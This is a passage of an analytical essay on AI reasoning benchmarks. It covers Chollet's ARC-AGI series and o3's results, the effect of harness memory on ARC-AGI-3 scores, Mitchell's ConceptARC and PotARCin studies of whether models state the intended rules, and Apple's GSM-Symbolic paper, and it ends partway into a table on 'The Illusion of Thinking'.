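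Chollet also did some reclassifying when he described o3 as "deep learning-guided program search", meaning that a neural network suggests which procedures to try and the system looks through them for one that works. He had recommended this approach as the best path to AGI before o3 existed, so he did not invent the category to rescue his theory. Gary Marcus, another critic, would go further and count o3 as partly symbolic. Chollet also pointed out that o3's "programs" were instructions in ordinary language rather than the executable code he had wanted, which a computer can run on the example grids to see whether it gives the right output. Without that check, he thought, another model had to judge the candidates and might judge them badly on unfamiliar problems.

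### Did o3 search?

All of this rested on Chollet's guess about how o3 worked, which he labelled as speculation. He supposed that o3, while answering, searched through many possible chains of thought, roughly as AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves. He also supposed that a second model scored the candidate chains.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler description. He called o1 "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said o3 came from more of that training. His description leaves no obvious place for a separate search program.

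The token counts in ARC Prize's table also support this. In the smaller semi-private run, o3 used 33.5 million tokens on 600 samples (6 for each of 100 puzzles), or about 56,000 tokens per sample. In the larger run, it used 5.7 billion tokens on 102,400 samples, again about 56,000 per sample. A deeper search should have made each sample longer, so OpenAI seems simply to have run the same process 170 times as often.

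Running it more often can help a great deal without any search in Chollet's sense. Suppose that one sample in four gives the right grid, and that the wrong grids all differ from one another. Among 6 samples, the right grid appears at least twice only 47% of the time:

$$1 - 0.75^6 - 6 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^5 \approx 0.47$$

Among 1,024 samples, the correct grid appears about 256 times and no other grid appears more than once, so picking the most common answer works almost every time. ARC Prize did not explain how OpenAI chose among the samples. OpenAI had used a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 samples for o1's best score on the AIME mathematics contest. This was a precedent for Chollet's "evaluator model", although the scorer worked on finished answers.

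Whether this counts as search depends on how the word is defined. Generating a thousand answers and choosing one is a crude kind of search. A single chain of thought can also include search, as when the model proposes a rule, finds that it fails on the second example and tries another. Chollet was probably right that o3 found its solutions by trying out candidate procedures, but no public evidence supports the specific mechanism he proposed, in which a judge guides the search through a tree of possibilities.

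Chollet also guessed that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written and labelled, and so could not learn the skill by itself as AlphaZero learns a board game. o3 may have depended on them, but DeepSeek soon showed that a similar model didn't have to, by training one without grading its intermediate steps.

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and the released model did worse than the one tested in December. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% on the semi-private puzzles at the "low" reasoning setting and 53% at "medium". At "high" it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, too few to score fairly because the puzzles it answered early tended to be the easy ones. OpenAI confirmed that the two models were different. The released one had less computation available while answering, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat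 and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC puzzles, though its training data probably included some from the web.

The fall from 75.7% to 53% therefore has at least three possible causes, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate them. Even 53% is ten times GPT-4o's score, so the fall doesn't restore the old claim. ARC Prize noted that systems writing a single chain of thought tended to top out at around 30%, and wondered whether o3 used some improved way of sampling. But it now called any explanation speculative, whereas the December report had been much more confident about the mechanism.

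### Reasoning or reading?

Some researchers had always doubted that the low scores of earlier models measured reasoning. A person sees an ARC puzzle as a picture, but a language model gets a string of numbers, as in the example above, and has to reconstruct the picture. In that grid, the cell directly below a given cell comes eight numbers later. In a grid 30 cells wide, the largest size ARC allows, it comes 30 numbers later. The vertical blue line, which a person notices first, appears in the string as a 1 repeated at regular intervals among other digits.

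Mikel Bober-Irizar, a machine-learning researcher who had worked on ARC, argued in December 2024 that models often failed the puzzles because they lost track of which cell was where. He sorted the puzzles by size and found that the models' scores fell steeply as the grids grew, even though larger grids do not usually have harder rules. People did about as well on large grids as on small ones.

If that is right, the four years of low scores were weaker evidence for Chollet's view than they seemed, because a model that cannot read the grids will score near zero whether or not it can reason. Chollet's favourite comparison, between GPT-4 and the brute-force programs that beat it, also becomes weaker, because those programs worked directly on the table of cells and didn't have to read the grids.

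The objection weakens the December result too, because o3 may have improved partly by reading the grids more carefully. A model with 56,000 tokens to use can write out the coordinates of every rectangle and check them. But poor reading cannot explain why the released o3 scored 53% on the first benchmark and only 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grids. The new puzzles needed more steps of reasoning, and that seems to be why o3 did so much worse.

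### ARC-AGI-2 and shorter timelines

Giving his interpretation of the o3 result in January 2025, Chollet called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest test of fluid intelligence he could have designed. He said that failing it showed a near-total inability to deal with unfamiliar situations, while passing it showed "non-zero fluid intelligence" but gave little indication of how much. This description makes the benchmark sound more modest than it had seemed when every language model was failing it. But it is still a concession, because he had previously held that language models had no fluid intelligence.

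ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, apply them in sequence, or use shapes as symbols. More than 400 people without training tried the puzzles, to make sure that people could solve all of them. Chollet had forecast that o3 would score under 30%, and the version that OpenAI released scored well below that.

Even so, he shortened his forecast for AGI. In August 2025 he said he expected it in about five years, down from his earlier estimate of ten. In March 2026 he put it in the early 2030s, roughly the same date. The shorter forecast suggests he no longer believed the field was on the wrong track. In its December 2025 review of the year, ARC Prize ranked the arrival of reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models, though it still maintained that AGI would need new ideas.

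Scores on ARC-AGI-2 caught up over the following year. The best entry in the 2025 competition, in which programs must run offline on limited hardware, solved 24% of the hidden puzzles at about 20 cents each. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the Grand Prize with 91.25%, a score also given in EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). A network trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a leading language model, reached 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That result is consistent with Chollet's old view that the puzzles need little stored knowledge, and it also shows how well a system built for one kind of puzzle can do.

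### ARC-AGI-3: games without rules

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. At the launch event, Chollet and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed how to measure intelligence (ARC Prize, 2026). Chollet had earlier accused OpenAI of holding the field back. The new benchmark replaces the puzzles with small games. At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win, so the player has to experiment to work out the mechanics, then guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones.

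The score rewards efficiency. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the AI took, $a$, with a baseline $h$ from people playing the game for the first time:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for very fast play. An AI that finishes a level in 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1% for it, and an unfinished level scores nothing. The formula is harsh, and it partly explains how low the first results were.

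At launch, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was about 0.5%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that no leading model had reached 1%. Chollet told Fast Company that any rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a commentary on that result, asked whether the low scores might matter little once models had better memory. OpenAI was already finding reasons to think so in the harness, the software that ARC Prize used to connect a model to the games. Its engineers had examined the harness because they were puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game did so poorly on some simple puzzles.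 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed both in its own harness, which kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next. When the record became too long, the harness had the model summarise it, which OpenAI calls compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

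In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported the next model's results on the semi-private games with both kinds of harness. By then ARC Prize called its own harness the Standard harness and used the term Provider Adapter for a harness that uses a company's own system for preserving reasoning.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
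|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose with its reasoning effort setting, from 38.6% at medium to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards. A model that retains its earlier conclusions apparently needs little reasoning for each move. Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that this was effectively human-level performance on the benchmark.

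The right-hand column is the better guide to what these models can learn to do. Chollet's question was whether a system can adapt to something new, and the system that people use does keep its reasoning. The adapter contains no information about the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would play badly too, and nobody would conclude that the person lacked fluid intelligence. ARC Prize keeps its harness generic so that it can compare companies on equal terms and expose a model's weaknesses. That is reasonable for a ranking, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on those terms in December.

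Other harnesses deserve more suspicion. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built one called Schema, which makes a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 reached 99% with Schema, while GPT-5.6 Sol was at 13.3% on the same public games with the official harness. Schema's designers had, however, decided how the model should think. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, they also reran the game with the stronger model and kept the better result. More importantly, they used the public games. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize does not accept public scores as a measure of progress, since developers can tune their systems to those games.

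Schema is nonetheless close to what Chollet had recommended in 2024, when he complained that o3's programs were written in ordinary language and could not be run. Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize observed that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Chollet can fairly claim he was right about the kind of representation a good problem-solver needs, but he had not expected a trained language model to come up with it by itself.

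For the second time, much of what had looked like a failure to reason turned out to come from how the test passed information to the model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had compared the logs and reasoning of two earlier models on every public game with a written strategy for that game. That comparison can show where a model went wrong, but not whether it would have gone wrong with its memory intact. The harness does not account for everything, though, because the best score under the unchanged Standard harness rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in under nine months. By Chollet's statement in the spring, such a rise is real progress towards AGI.

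### Moving goalposts, or one criterion?

Each time models have done well on one of Chollet's benchmarks, ARC Prize has produced a harder one, and sceptics call this moving the goalposts. Chollet replied in the o3 report that AGI will have arrived when it is "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Under that criterion, a new benchmark tests whether AGI has arrived. If ordinary people can do its tasks and the best AI can't, there is still a gap. "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI," the project team wrote when it previewed ARC-AGI-3, as quoted by The Decoder.

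The dates mostly favour him. He published the criterion on the same day as o3's score, so it wasn't a prediction about ARC-AGI-1, but it was on record before ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 appeared. ARC Prize had been working on ARC-AGI-2 since 2022, long before any model came close to solving the original, and it announced in the same report that it had begun a third version. It now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This is close to his 2019 paper, which defined intelligence by the efficiency of learning.

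The criterion has also produced a useful measurement of how long each set of puzzles lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years before a general model did well on it, and ARC-AGI-2 lasted between one and two. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 99.9%, with the adapter, in less than six months. Chollet has found tasks that people can do and AI can't every time he has looked, but each set has lasted a much shorter time than the one before.

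It has become harder to say what counts as easy for people, though. ARC Prize checks that people can solve every task, but a typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, because the 100% baseline comes from people who played efficiently. If the semi-private games are about as hard, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is already above that average. So for some months in 2026, a model could score well below "human level" on the chart and still do better than the average tester.

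The criterion also never gives a conclusive answer. If ARC Prize one day fails to write a task that is easy for people and hard for AI, that might mean none exists, or only that its designers have run out of ideas. Chollet could reasonably deny for a while that the criterion had been met, and it would be hard to say when he was just being stubborn.

ARC-AGI-4, which ARC Prize plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, will further strain the rule Chollet announced in 2024, which was to look for tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. According to Faisal, the new benchmark targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that can't be solved without a new idea. ARC Prize had noticed that the AI systems behind the year's mathematical proofs used much the same abilities as its games demand, such as setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring, and it went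 looking for something beyond them. But most people rarely have a new idea, and very few can have one on request. If untrained people do well on ARC-AGI-4 and the models don't, Chollet will have applied his rule. If people struggle as well, low AI scores will no longer show the gap he said he was looking for, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be fair. ARC Prize tried its earlier puzzles on hundreds of untrained people before testing models on them, so the human results for ARC-AGI-4 should settle the question.

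## Melanie Mitchell: right answers and the rules behind them

Chollet asked whether a model could solve a puzzle unlike any it had seen, and Mitchell also wanted to know how it got the answer. As a graduate student in the 1980s, she worked with Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, on a program called Copycat that solved analogies between short strings of letters. For example, if "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people say "ijl", because they see the last letter moving one place along the alphabet. Mitchell considers this ability to see one pattern in different situations central to intelligence, because it lets people apply old knowledge to new cases. She thought language models largely lacked it, and in the 2023 tests GPT-4 solved 33% of her group's grid puzzles, while people solved 91%.

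Mitchell's second line of evidence came from letter-string analogies. Another group had reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched people on these problems. Martha Lewis and Mitchell then altered the problems in ways that did not hurt people's performance, and the GPT models did worse. According to the University of Amsterdam (2025), they concluded that the models often relied on superficial patterns and generalised across variations much less well than people do. These were not reasoning models, and o3 was a harder case for her argument.

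### Two doubts about o3

In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published within days of the o3 announcement, Mitchell (2024) called the model's performance on ARC "quite amazing" and raised two doubts.

The first was about how much training and computation o3 used. Mitchell had liked ARC because Chollet meant solvers to need almost no practice, only a few examples of each rule, and preferably little computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the puzzles and let it make up to 1,024 attempts at each puzzle. On social media Mitchell called this "brute-force compute", but she retracted the term in the post. Because a trained model proposes sensible candidates, she now compared the process to heuristic search, which the chess program Deep Blue used to look ahead through promising moves.

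This doubt now looks weaker. o3 had already scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, and about a thousand more attempts per puzzle added only 12 points. In September 2026, Beger, Yi and Mitchell reported in *PotARCin* that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84–89% of ARC's public training puzzles without voting among many attempts, although the companies had probably trained the models on those puzzles.

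Mitchell also questioned whether o3 used the concepts that the puzzles were meant to test. She gave the example of a neural network that learned to play the video game Breakout very well. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, it played much worse, so it had apparently never learned what a paddle was. She suggested testing o3 on variants of the puzzles, and on the same concepts outside ARC, to find out whether it had the same weakness.

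### Grading the rule as well as the answer

Mitchell's group returned to ConceptARC, the collection of 480 puzzles from 2023, to test o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025). The group first posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in February and October 2026.

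Each model saw the puzzles both as rows of digits, with one digit per colour, and as pictures. It had one attempt and had to return the finished grid and a rule in plain English. The team ran o3 at low and medium reasoning effort and the other two models at roughly medium, with and without permission to write and run Python code. It compared the models with people from the 2023 study, who had seen the puzzles as pictures. Those people got 73% right on the first attempt; the 91% reported earlier counted correct answers within three attempts.

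| Solver | Digits | Digits, with Python | Pictures | Pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 68.3% | 67.9% | 6.7% | 18.1% |
| o3, medium effort | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | | | 73% | |

Only o3 beat people, and only when the grids were given as digits. Claude would have reached 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in the wrong format, for example with commas between the rows. More reasoning effort helped o3 with digits, but with pictures it gained mainly from Python. The models often misjudged how many rows and columns a picture had, and Python let them use image-processing software to work this out.

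The team then read the rules and sorted them into three classes. A *correct-intended* rule captures the concept the designer had in mind. A *correct-unintended* rule fits all the examples in some other way. An *incorrect* rule does not fit the examples. An early poster, Beger, Fu and colleagues' *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, includes a puzzle in which the solver must list the colours of nested shapes from the outside in. These two small grids, made up for illustration, have the same rule:

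```
Grid A          Grid B
2 2 2 2 2       2 2 2 2 2 2 2
2 3 3 3 2       2 3 3 3 3 3 2
2 3 4 3 2       2 3 3 3 3 3 2
2 3 3 3 2       2 3 3 3 3 3 2
2 2 2 2 2       2 3 3 3 3 3 2
                2 3 3 3 3 3 2
                2 2 2 2 2 2 2
```

o3's rule was to list the colours from the most frequent to the least frequent. In grid A, colour 2 fills 16 cells, colour 3 fills 8 and colour 4 fills 1, so o3's rule gives 2, 3, 4, which is right. An outer frame usually has more cells than whatever is inside it. In grid B, however, the frame has 24 cells and the solid square inside has 25, so o3's rule gives 3, 2 and the correct answer is 2, 3. On the actual puzzle o3 produced the right grid, and a test that checked only the grid would have given it full marks.

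Sorting rules in this way takes judgment, so four members of the team independently graded the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, a measure that allows for lucky agreement, was 0.70:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. These figures imply a $p_e$ of about 0.49, so the graders agreed far more often than expected by chance but still disagreed on about one rule in seven.

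The next table covers right answers only. The models worked from digits at medium effort, with Python.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Incorrect rule | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers therefore came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's.

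Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. When the puzzles were given as digits, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for only about 57% of the puzzles, whether or not its grid was right. When they were given as pictures, it got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40%, because it often found the rule in a picture puzzle but produced the wrong grid. Its accuracy was 46 points lower with pictures than with digits, but its score for stating the rule, the measure Mitchell's group cares about, was only 17 points lower. Beger and colleagues therefore conclude that accuracy overstates the models' abstract reasoning in text and understates it in images.

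### Testing the argument

The comparison between o3's 27% and people's 7% is weaker than it looks. The team could not classify the rules behind nearly a fifth of people's right answers, because the rules were missing or too vague. If all of those answers had come from shortcuts, only 74.0% of people's right answers would have come from intended rules, almost the same as o3's 72.7%. Leaving those answers out raises the figure for people to 91.1%. The true figure is probably closer to 91.1%, since someone can solve a puzzle properly and then describe the rule vaguely, but the records cannot confirm this.

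People also saw pictures, while the models were given digits. For one puzzle about top and bottom objects, Gemini proposed a rule that sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, which would hardly occur to someone looking at coloured shapes. A person given rows of digits might well notice numerical patterns too, though Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that they are disputing the inference, made by companies and commentators, that high scores on the digit version are evidence of humanlike abstraction.

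They did run a small check on the digits, similar to Kambhampati's renaming test. They replaced each digit in ARC puzzles with a symbol such as "@" or "#" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2, a newer model. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They suspect that training on ARC had fitted the model to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process. Either way, GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

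A stated rule also may not show how the model found the answer. The team found that the rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases (98% for o3). But a model could produce a grid some other way and then write a rule to fit it, and Kambhampati's maze experiments give some reason to worry about this. When the team ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only a little over half of the cases, so the classification describes a single attempt better than how a model usually reasons.

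Nor is it obvious that an unintended rule should count against a model at all. Two or three examples are always compatible with many rules, and "most frequent first" describes a real regularity. Beger and colleagues say that they do not regard such rules as incorrect, and that unhumanlike reasoning can be useful, for instance in finding patterns in protein sequences. Their data do show that these rules are less reliable. The percentages for o3 work out as follows:

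| o3's rule | Right grid | Wrong grid | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended but fits the examples | 76 | 61 | 55% |

Gemini's figures are almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Harder puzzles may produce both more shortcuts and more mistakes, which would explain part of the gap. Even so, a rule that fits the examples by coincidence will often fail on the next grid, and a user who wants the answer a person would give has good reason to prefer the intended rule.

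This supports a narrower claim than the one Mitchell's group had made about GPT-4. By the group's own 2023 definition, finding a rule such as "remove the two smallest shapes" from a few examples and applying it to a new grid is abstract reasoning. So o3 could form abstractions, but they often differed from the ones people form. ConceptARC's puzzles were grouped by intended concept from the start, and Mitchell asked about o3's concepts ten months before the study appeared, so she did not invent this distinction to explain away a good score.

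### The charge that nothing could refute it

Mitchell has faced a harsher criticism, that no test result could count against her position. On this view, she takes a model's failure as confirming her doubts and calls its success a shortcut.

This has some merit. In 2023 her group treated low accuracy as evidence that GPT-4 could not abstract, and in 2025 it declined to treat high accuracy as evidence that o3 could. The picture results add to the problem, because they show that a model can grasp a rule and still score badly. GPT-4 may also have grasped the rule in some of the tasks it failed, so the 2023 scores were weaker evidence than they seemed at the time.

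But the ConceptARC study would have counted against Mitchell if 91% of o3's right answers had come with the intended rules, and its findings on pictures do favour the models. Her 2024 post had already described the kind of test that would answer her question.

PotARCin is the group's attempt at such a test. The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", a term other researchers use for success on a benchmark that hides a failure to grasp the concept. A model sees the examples for an ARC puzzle and must use the rule in five ways, each time in a fresh conversation:

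- write a Python program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it, with no mistakes;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

The three models already mentioned and two Chinese ones, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5, passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the 400 training puzzles, 25 to 52 points below their scores on the ordinary version. On 50 puzzles the team wrote itself, they scored 1–8%. They also often contradicted their own rule after writing a correct program for it. That is strong evidence for Mitchell's view, because anyone who has stated a rule correctly ought to recognise when a grid breaks it.

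The low totals are less impressive, partly because a solver that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time will pass all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Beger and colleagues publish the corresponding figure for each model so that readers can allow for this. More importantly, they did not report how people do on all five tests. For the new puzzles, they checked only that at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the right output grid. Most people cannot write a Python program, let alone one that gets about 300 grids right, so a human score might be low as well.

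The missing human score makes the charge harder to test. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a conversation recorded in July 2026, the mathematician Steven Strogatz asked Mitchell what would count as evidence that an AI understands. She replied that there was probably no single notion of real understanding, and that deep understanding might mean understanding along many dimensions. A sceptic can always add another dimension. If the group fixed the list at these five dimensions and measured people on them, a model that matched people would refute the charge, at least for puzzles of this kind.

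The models in both studies are also no longer among the best. GPT-6 Astra's success in the ARC-AGI-3 games is relevant to Mitchell's question, because a rule that fitted a game's first level by coincidence would tend to fail on later levels. Nobody has published an assessment of the rules Astra used.

### "Alien intelligence"

In March 2026 Mitchell still doubted the general claim. Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, asked whether language models were the best route to humanlike intelligence. Mitchell said that dealing with novelty takes something like a "world model", an internal picture of how things work, and that making analogies is part of this ability. She did not think language models had it yet. She was agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, and said she was fascinated by AI and not one of its "die-hard" haters.

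In *Jagged Intelligence*, a June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell accepts that AI systems have won olympiad gold medals and helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, but argues that right answers can still come for the wrong reasons. In one case, a network that classified skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors had photographed malignant lesions with a ruler more often than benign ones.

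By the time of the Quanta conversation, published in August, she was calling AI an "alien" kind of intelligence. She had used the phrase in the title of an invited talk in December 2025, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*. It means that these systems learn and reason very differently from people, although they learn from human writing. Babies and animals are alien in a similar sense, since researchers cannot simply ask them what they are thinking, and psychologists have spent about a century devising ways around this. Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow those methods, and she set out six principles:

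1. Be aware of the human tendency to see a humanlike mind in anything that produces fluent English.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, and run control experiments.
3. Make new variations of the test items, to see whether the ability is robust.
4. Find out why a system gets its results, because it does not have to be a black box.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the kinds of failure, and welcome negative results.

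Her example for the second principle is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that it failed when it couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer, because it had been reading people's faces. Mitchell described a similar control for an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams. When researchers removed the diagrams, the system could still answer the questions, so it must have been getting the answers from the wording.

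The principles are sensible, but her own studies do not fully meet them. Meeting the second principle would require a control group of people working from digits and a group attempting all five PotARCin tasks.

Strogatz also asked her about mathematics. In May an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about points in a plane, by joining two areas of mathematics in a new way. In 2021 Mitchell had told him that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance beyond the domain they trained on. She now pointed out that she had been discussing a network that played an Atari game. She did not know how to apply the idea of transfer to a model trained on practically everything, especially in mathematics. Her reply is partly a fair correction, but she also gives up the old test without replacing it.

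She said the result itself was creative because it brought two unexpected things together to make something that works. It reminded her of EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that she dated to the 1970s, which combined ideas by the hundred and left a person to pick out the few good ones. She wondered how many wrong paths the OpenAI model had tried and how it identified the right one. Four months later, a computer checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so at least that part of the sorting no longer needs a person.

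Mitchell was most surprised in recent years that training on huge amounts of human language and images could get this far. "I never would've dreamed it," she said. But she doubted that success in pure mathematics would carry over to everything else, and compared it with Deep Blue's defeat of the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which did not lead to much in other fields. She quoted an old saying in AI that easy things are hard and hard things are easy. The comparison understates what has changed, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while the systems that now prove theorems are general models that people also use to write software and analyse data.

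## Apple's puzzle experiments and the dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In October 2024, machine-learning researchers at Apple followed Mitchell's advice and tested language models by varying the details of school mathematics problems. Eight months later, four of them and two new colleagues published "The Illusion of Thinking", a much more famous paper about puzzles. Both papers concluded that language models fall short of real reasoning. The second started a public dispute in which each side relied on some bad arguments.

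### School mathematics with the details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) builds on GSM8K, a popular set of about 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The problems are public, so models may have been trained on them. The researchers turned 100 of them into templates with slots for names and numbers and filled in each template 50 times, producing 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They ran these tests on 25 models, including o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini.

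Changing the names in the problems changed the scores a little, and changing the numbers changed them more. The group then made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. The longest version adds a rate of $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes and a 25% discount on bills over $10, so the same call costs $18.

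A final variant adds a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | One more clause | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
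|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that current language models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The small models fit that description quite well, since adding two clauses to a problem roughly halved their scores. o1-preview did not, because it scored as well on the longest problems as on the ordinary ones. The group reported this in an appendix and said that o1-preview still shared the other models' limitations, citing the last column of the results table.

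That column is the best evidence in the paper. In one problem, o1-preview took 10% off today's prices because the question mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. Most models still made such mistakes after seeing eight worked examples of the same problem without the irrelevant remark. Some of the problems are unfair, though. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The answer key ignores the donation, but a reasonable person might wonder why the question mentions it.

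The group also stressed how much each model's score varied among the 50 versions, and said that nobody would expect this of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. But suppose a solver has a 79% chance of getting each question right, which was Gemma's average. On tests of 100 questions, luck alone gives its scores a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.79 \times 0.21}{100}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

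Gemma's actual figure was 3.0. The drop from the original questions to the new ones is more interesting, because contamination would cause such a drop. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was towards the top of the range. Critics using a different statistical test found the drops too small to be significant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that this follows from the critics' assumptions.

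### Four puzzles that get harder

"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) tested models on puzzles instead of exams, partly because of contamination. Shojaee and colleagues noticed that models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people's scores rose, so the 2024 questions may have leaked into the training data. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty one step at a time and check every move with a program.

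In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its plain version, V3. They also tested a smaller model trained on R1's output and o3-mini at two effort settings. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt failed if it included a single illegal move.

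| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Where accuracy fell to about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
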